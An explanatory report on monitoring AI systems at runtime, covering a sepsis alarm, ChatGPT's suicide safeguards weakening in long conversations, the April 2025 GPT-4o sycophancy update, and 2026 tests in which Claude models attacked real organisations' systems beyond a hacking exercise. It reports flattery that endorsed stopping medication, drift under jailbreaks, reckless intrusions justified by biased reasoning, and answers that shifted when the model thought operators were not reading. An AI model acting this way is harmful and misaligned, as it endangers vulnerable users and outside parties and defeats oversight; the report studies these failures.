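The outcomes may also mislead, because staff act on the alarms. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians who respond to an alert may prevent the predicted illness, which makes a correct alarm look false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 treats as evidence of a suspected infection, so the alarm contributes to the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates at their four sites had not changed after the revised model arrived.

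Only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after release, according to a study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

### What a check on one prediction can catch

Some faults can be detected from a single prediction. Epic found that the revised model's scores vary too much in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and it recommends discarding them. Software can apply that rule to each score as it appears. But some patients develop sepsis before the blood count arrives. At Michigan, this happened in 30% of stays with sepsis, and the rule left those patients with no usable score before sepsis began.

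No such rule could distinguish the two hospitals in the worked example, because a false alarm would be unsurprising in either. Of 20 alarms with known outcomes, about nine should be right in the first hospital and about three in the second, which is enough to tell the hospitals apart roughly 95% of the time. The second hospital would need about 175 patients to collect 20 alarms, and then perhaps another two weeks to learn the last outcomes.

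A hospital can do much of this before anyone relies on the alarm. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently first, with its scores hidden from clinicians, as Mass General Brigham did with the revised version. Patients get no benefit from the model during the trial, and the results cover only those months. Once the model is in use, counting alerts per day is easy and would have revealed the surge of 2020, but it doesn't show whether the extra alerts were right. If the hospital switches the model off, it stops the false alarms but also loses the true ones.

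A hospital might require at least one sepsis alarm in five to be right. This rule is precise, and a breach is easy to recognise from a month of records, but no single alarm can breach it. Checking each prediction more strictly would not help enforce the rule, because the information needed for the check does not yet exist when the alarm goes off.

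## Long conversations: ChatGPT's safeguards and lost instructions

A chatbot's context can change within an hour as a conversation grows. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that long conversations could weaken ChatGPT's safeguards for people at risk of suicide.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company published it on August 26, after the New York Times reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not name the family or discuss the cause of any particular death. The lawsuit's allegations do not by themselves establish what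 part ChatGPT played.

If someone wrote that they wanted to hurt themselves, ChatGPT was meant to give no instructions for doing so, acknowledge their feelings and direct them to help, such as the 988 hotline in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold such instructions and respond supportively. Classifiers also blocked replies that went against this training, and ChatGPT suggested taking a break during very long sessions.

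OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline when someone first speaks of suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be. It also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of harmful content and let it through. This made the first problem worse, because the classifiers were meant to catch what the model's training failed to prevent.

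A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. That autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated model followed the company's rules in 91% of suicide-related tests, up from 77%, and was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

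OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further training to help ChatGPT connect a request with warning signs earlier in the conversation. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in tests on suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests on harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. The 2025 and 2026 figures must come from different tests or measures, because a rate of 95% cannot rise by half. OpenAI designed the later tests around difficult cases, which probably explains why there was so much room for improvement.

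### The same task in one message or several

Outside researchers have studied a related failure using tasks with answers they can score. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same task either in one message or in pieces over several messages. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

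The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. They ran each combination of task, model and format ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the task came in pieces. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording did not explain the drop.

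Repeating each task allowed the researchers to separate lost ability from lost reliability:

aptitude = 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71 out of 100, and its 10th-percentile score fell from 70 to 20. The model could often still do the task, but its success depended much more on chance.

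Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, and real users rarely limit so strictly what they reveal in each message. The scoring, however, favoured the conversations, since a model could answer after every message and was scored on its best attempt. Splitting a task into two messages was enough to cause the loss, and most tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens. The weakness therefore does not require a long conversation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the long exchanges that worried OpenAI.

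### Models of 2026

Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on 414 of the original tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several. The table shows four of the newer models, with the one-message score first.

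| Model | Maths | Programming | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% → 77% | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% → 73% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% → 65% | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 56% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

The gap has nearly closed in programming. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because companies now train models on conversations about code. The models still lose roughly half their accuracy or more on database queries and tool calls. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and might do better.

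In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran all six original tasks on five models, and every model still lost accuracy overall. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

A stronger model did much better in an easier test. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found that GPT-5.5's maths score fell only from 99% to 96% when the user added information in two later messages. Its web research score fell by 19 points with the same change. When the user made six changes in all, including revising details and switching tasks, its maths score fell to 80.5%.

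Average scores can also hide a loss of reliability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models that could look up documents. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

Scores also fall over the course of conversations with real questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own follow-up questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Some of that drop may be due to harder questions, which the test can't rule out because it has no one-message version of these conversations for comparison. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on an opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The judge in that test had no access to evidence from earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked some good answers down.

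### Rejected ideas that stay in force

Users also withdraw instructions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user pricing four bags suggests two instead, then decides against it. The task is unchanged, but the number two is now in the context. Such rejected proposals lowered average accuracy by a further 8 points, compared with 5.5 for accepted changes and 4.4 for harmless clarifications.

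About 60% of the answers that were correct without the proposal but wrong with it contained the rejected content. The models often mistook something the user had mentioned for something the user wanted. After four rounds in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was almost 21 points lower than in the ordinary conversation.

Repeating the current instructions helps. When Tack and colleagues restated all of the user's current requirements at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when it received the whole task in one message. Some of the loss remained even with a correct and complete statement of the task, presumably because the older text was still in the conversation.

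### Why models lose track

The idea that models build on their own early guesses has the best experimental support. Before the user mentions melting, a model might calculate that Jay needs 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. It might then adjust this answer instead of starting again. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours, which gives 4.2 hours. This total is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

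Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies influenced its final answer by replacing each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the final answer became correct in 303 of 595 conversations that had failed, but became wrong in 195 of 1,329 that had succeeded. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in a test of 40 conversations with one model, the edited versions scored much higher than unedited reruns.

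Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score across all tasks by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average gap between scores with one message and with several. It helped with tool calls but hurt programming, probably because the earlier code contained useful work. Early guesses explain many individual failures, but deleting all the model's replies is a poor general remedy.

Another explanation is that attention becomes too thinly spread. When a model processes a token, it gives each token in the available context a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

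weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ).

If all attention scores were equal, a 50-token instruction would get 5% of the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in one of 100,000. In practice, models learn during training to give relevant tokens higher scores, so the instruction can lose much less weight as the context grows.

The experiments offer little support for this explanation in conversations of ordinary length. Li and colleagues replaced each original reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the reply's word count. The improvement was almost the same as with a single "Acknowledged" (0.068 against 0.069), so it did not come from shortening the text. They also measured attention inside one model and found no pattern that held across tasks. Extra text can still lower accuracy, which fell by about 8 points after four rounds of harmless clarification in Chen and colleagues'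 tests. These results do not rule out dilution in conversations of hundreds of messages.

Drift from the assistant's trained character comes closest to the failure OpenAI described. Developers train a model to behave like a helpful assistant, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely it keeps to that character:

position = a · v.

Here, a is the model's average activation over tokens, and v is a direction associated with the assistant character. Some users deliberately pushed the model away from this character, either with a single jailbreak or gradually. In other conversations, the subject matter alone caused the drift, and the model then reinforced delusions, supported social isolation or encouraged suicidal thoughts.

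The researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the activations could move along this direction, and harmful behaviour decreased. Because they intervened in the model, this is stronger evidence that drift contributes to harm than a correlation would be. But the evidence comes from individual case studies and does not show that ChatGPT failed for the same reason.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides broader evidence of how models behave, but does not establish why. Sixteen models wrote replies within real conversations, and a judge checked them against rules on undesirable behaviour such as flattery. All 15 models with comparable results broke at least one rule more often over a conversation than when answering an opening message. Grok 4.7's rate was 39% over a conversation and 32% on an opening message. Part of the increase arises because more replies give a model more chances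 to break a rule. Flattery can also have a cause outside the conversation, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The remaining explanation is that models see too few long conversations in training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained small models to ask for missing information instead of guessing. They then used each model's own answers to tasks stated fully in one message to guide its answers in conversation. On maths problems given in pieces, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original one-message scores.

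The models therefore already had the ability, and suitable training could bring it out. This fits the idea that earlier training lacked such exchanges, but does not prove that this caused the problem. The training also taught the models to wait for information, so it may have worked by preventing early guesses. Chen and colleagues' similar method raised average accuracy by 10.8 points across four models, but one model's maths score after rejected proposals fell from 38% to 23%. Neither experiment tested whether such training preserves safety behaviour over a long emotional conversation.

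### What memory carries into the next conversation

Starting a new conversation can clear away the model's earlier bad guesses. Laban and colleagues advise a user whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to collect all the requests into one message, then use that message to start a new conversation. For someone in crisis, this may also remove the warning signs that would have made the model careful.

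OpenAI responded by storing "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

Such notes make an earlier conversation a runtime condition of the next one. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, a position paper without new experiments, describes the software that chooses what reaches the model as a function:

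c = I(x),

where x is everything that could inform an answer and c is what the model receives. Relevant information may be unavailable, a summary may distort it, or the software may fail to select it. The model may also ignore information that reaches it intact.

OpenAI's summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in its own evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake can affect later conversations. If a summary recorded the plot of a user's novel as the user's own plans, later replies could become needlessly guarded. OpenAI found that responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, but that average could hide problems for the few people whose summaries were inaccurate.

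Condensing a long history can cause similar errors within a single task. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how personal assistants used earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changed. GPT-5's performance barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, and its failures shifted from declining to answer towards confusing where information came from.

### One reply or the whole conversation

A classifier that checks only the latest reply can catch explicit instructions for self-harm, regardless of how long the conversation has been or why the model produced them. OpenAI's classifiers missed some such content because they rated its severity too low. Stricter thresholds would catch more of it but also block more harmless replies.

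Other dangers can't be detected at that level. A request for help with a farewell letter is ordinary if the person is changing jobs, but alarming if they wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. The finished letter might be the same in both cases, so a check would need the earlier message to tell them apart. If the person had since opened a new chat, it would also need a stored note.

Reading the whole conversation after every exchange can be expensive. Suppose a conversation has 200 exchanges of 300 tokens each. Checking each exchange alone means reading 60,000 tokens in total, while rereading everything each time means reading

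300 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 6,030,000 tokens.

Rereading the conversation only after every twentieth exchange would take 330,000 tokens, but a problem could go unnoticed for up to 19 exchanges. Storing earlier computations can also save work. A probe like the one in Anthropic's classifiers could avoid the rereading, but it would have to learn to recognise a gradual change in someone's condition.

A wider view also produces false alarms. Someone who mentioned despair months ago may now have an ordinary question about medication. Since dangerous conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate check could flag many more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, as with the sepsis alarm. ChatGPT can respond to a flag by answering the safe part of the request and offering support instead of refusing, which makes a mistake less harmful to the user.

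Catching a lost instruction requires checking the system's output against what the user currently wants, so something has to keep track of those wishes. Chen and colleagues describe a user who wants data on employees under 30, considers changing the limit to 32 and then rejects the idea. A query with the limit at 32 would run without error and look sensible, so only that check would catch the mistake. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what its simulated user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after the user had changed two details, but only 82% of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

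## An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users: GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could flatter people from their first message. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, praising them or approving of their actions more than the facts warrant. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. The behaviour came not from an attack but from OpenAI's own training, which had begun to reward replies that users liked.

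### Four days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on May 2 and gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

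Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that one user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication, telling them "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another said it had praised them for saving a toaster at the expense of several animals in a variant of the trolley problem. These are users' own reports, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. But OpenAI described the model's behaviour in similarly serious terms, writing that it had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health.

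Withdrawing the update did not remove all the flattery. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version and lose the late-March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

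### How users' ratings changed the model

OpenAI first trains a model on large amounts of text and then on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Several reward signals contribute to the score. In simplified form,

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r rates one quality, such as correctness, safety or popularity with users, and each w is the weight OpenAI gives it.

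The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

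Invented numbers show how that can happen. A frank reply to a poor business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours the frank reply as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w, or w < 0.43.

Suppose w starts at 0.2 and three separate changes each raise it by 0.1. An engineer who tests any one change alone finds that the frank reply still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. With all three changes, w is 0.5 and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

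OpenAI has not given the actual weights in either account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from its teams, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

The flattery was emergent in the sense that nobody planned it, but people had foreseen the risk. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sycophancy may also be emergent in the sense that it increases with model size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer.

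### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch. Most of these dealt with malicious users, and some dealt with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave a few candidate versions to a small number of users and compared the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The test was badly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had just become a training reward. A model that had learned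 to win approval would do well whether or not its answers were good.

OpenAI's in-house experts also talk to each new model before release, and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some experts were more worried about tone and style. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

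Real use exposed the problem within two days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI says it had not fully recognised how many now came for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This change in use was itself a distribution shift. But a handful of testers had noticed the problem before release, so finding it did not require use on this scale.

### What flattery does to people

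Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used

endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving + disapproving replies),

with a language model sorting the replies. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those. They endorsed 47% of a third set of actions, which involved deception, illegality or other harm. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general advice, the models' rate was more than double that of people.

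The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effect on their judgement was larger there, and it didn't depend on how warm the reply's tone was or whether they thought a person had written it.

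One model approved and the other disapproved, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not check who later apologised.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a smaller experiment that helps a little with the missing comparison. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. People who used the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer answers. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

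### Flattery in newer models

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

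The figures from real traffic are more convincing, though OpenAI calls them preliminary. OpenAI does not say whether it used a separate grader for testing, and a model trained on a score tends to do well on that score. Thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI in this way in April. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

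Outside researchers have trouble checking such improvements. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different levels of sycophancy in the chat product and the developer interface, so a test through the developer interface may not reflect what ordinary users receive. The wording of a prompt also affects sycophancy. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) described the same situation in several ways and compared the replies. Models were often more sycophantic when the prompt applied emotional pressure or showed an obvious wish for reassurance, and tended to be less so when it presented a counter-view.

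OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to remove too much of the flattery. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Changes to how OpenAI approves a release

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Some of these changes are visible in OpenAI's publications. The GPT-5 system card has a section on sycophancy, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a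 full safety report on an incremental update. It is harder to tell from outside whether testers' doubts now carry more weight in close decisions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer way to forecast how common a fault will be after a model's release. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then label the new replies, and the share with the fault is the forecast.

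OpenAI tested this on 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall as the method, because many rates barely moved.

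The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, but HH's flattery was common enough for users to notice at once. OpenAI's published examples are faults such as sexual content and lying about tools. The same method could count flattery if it had a grader for it.

### Scoring flattery one reply at a time

Software could have caught a few of the April replies. A classifier could detect congratulations for giving up prescribed medicine, though it would sometimes interrupt a person who had stopped on a doctor's advice. Most of the flattery was harder to catch with a rule. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. No sensible rule would forbid telling a user that, but a chatbot that tells everyone their idea has potential is useless as an adviser.

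It also matters who receives the praise, because encouragement that helps a nervous student may strengthen someone else's delusion. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The fault in HH therefore lay in how often it flattered users and which users it flattered. Like the hospital's rule about the share of correct alarms, a limit on how often a model flatters applies across many replies, so no single reply can break it.

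Someone who favours checks at every step could answer that OpenAI already scores individual replies, so software could do it live and block the worst. That is feasible, but it would probably have missed most of what went wrong. Suppose flattery scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an update raises the average from 0.3 to 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a check that blocks everything above 0.8 would stop only about one reply in 740. Yet the average of just 100 replies has a standard error of

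0.1 ÷ √100 = 0.01,

so anyone who compared the averages would see the change immediately. The same scores are weak evidence for blocking a reply and strong evidence for holding back an update.

Even a good score does not show whether praise was deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SycoDrift, a test with notes on whether each user's claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. The grader can use these notes to distinguish proper agreement from agreement with a user who needed correcting. A live check has no such notes, so it would have to determine whether the user was right.

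Lowering sycophancy scores may also make a chatbot less warm. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had 877 people rate conversations between a chatbot and a user. The raters distinguished uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Their ratings linked excitement to favourable impressions of the chatbot, and sycophancy as a whole to empathy. A check that blocked every high-scoring reply would therefore block some that people value for good reasons.

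OpenAI's first remedy was a revised system prompt, which entered the context of every conversation at almost no cost. It acted at runtime without judging individual replies. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. OpenAI considers such instructions weaker than changes in training, but it also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use after the withdrawal.

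OpenAI could have stopped HH most cheaply before its release, by scoring a few hundred of its replies against the previous version's on the same conversations. The computing would have cost almost nothing. But OpenAI would still have had to withhold an update that its trial users preferred, and a company that withholds updates whenever testers feel uneasy will sometimes delay a harmless one.

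## Cyber tests that reached the real internet: Claude, 2026

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during several tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests, leaving off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

### Four exercises with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The designers therefore intended the model to attack computers, but only those in the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,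 the company that built the exercises. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

In three of the four incidents, the model had also run out of ways to solve the exercise as intended. The table is based on the fuller account that Anthropic published on September 9.

| Model | State of the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
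| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded and changed the company's user records | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that required a public software registry | Published a harmful package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
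| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 records of test runs, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. That search missed some records of runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August. Anthropic then searched a wider set of about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

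### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not act as intended. The prompt had given Claude false information, and Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat what it found as part of a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

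By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two faults in the models to the operational one. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and recklessness, which means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

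The comforting example weakened too. Researchers reran the internal research model from the point at which it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If every further ten actions had brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of a stop within 100 actions would have been

1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43.

Anthropic points out that a model's decisions about whether to continue may not be independent. If it continues once, it may keep doing so, and the attack could then go on indefinitely.

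METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents, with wide access to records and staff. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The explanation of the Claude incidents therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's own analysis.

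### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

The researchers' main experiments used resampling. They went back to a chosen point in the record of a run, changed some of the text, and let the model continue from there many times. Since the model writes out its reasoning between actions, they could compare that reasoning with its actions.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered. When outside security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

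To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% was real.

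These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, which nobody had asked during the run. The copies had also not read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and anyone who trusts such a prompt should need more convincing. Suppose the prompt leaves a 1% chance that the network is real, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each clue is twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. Then

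odds after n independent clues = (1 ÷ 99) × 2ⁿ.

One clue raises the chance to about 2%, so dismissing it is sensible. Seven clues raise it to about 56% (odds of 128 to 99), and Mythos 5 saw far more than seven. The clues were not fully independent, because a very thorough simulation would explain many of them at once. But Mythos 5 could have tested the network systematically, as the internal research model did, and it never tried.

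Mythos 5's answers to direct questions also changed during the run. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Software summarized the model's context twice. The figure dropped after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so a model's view of its situation may depend heavily on what a summary keeps. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described their question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

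Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers altered the tool outputs to look more like those of a real network. The share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the change. In one replay, its output described the registry as looking either real or like a very complete simulation, and it proceeded anyway.

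Mythos 5 behaved differently when a single line stated outright that the server was on the public internet. None of those replays continued along the original route, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Mythos 5 could therefore act on the knowledge that a system was real, but only when the text said so unambiguously.

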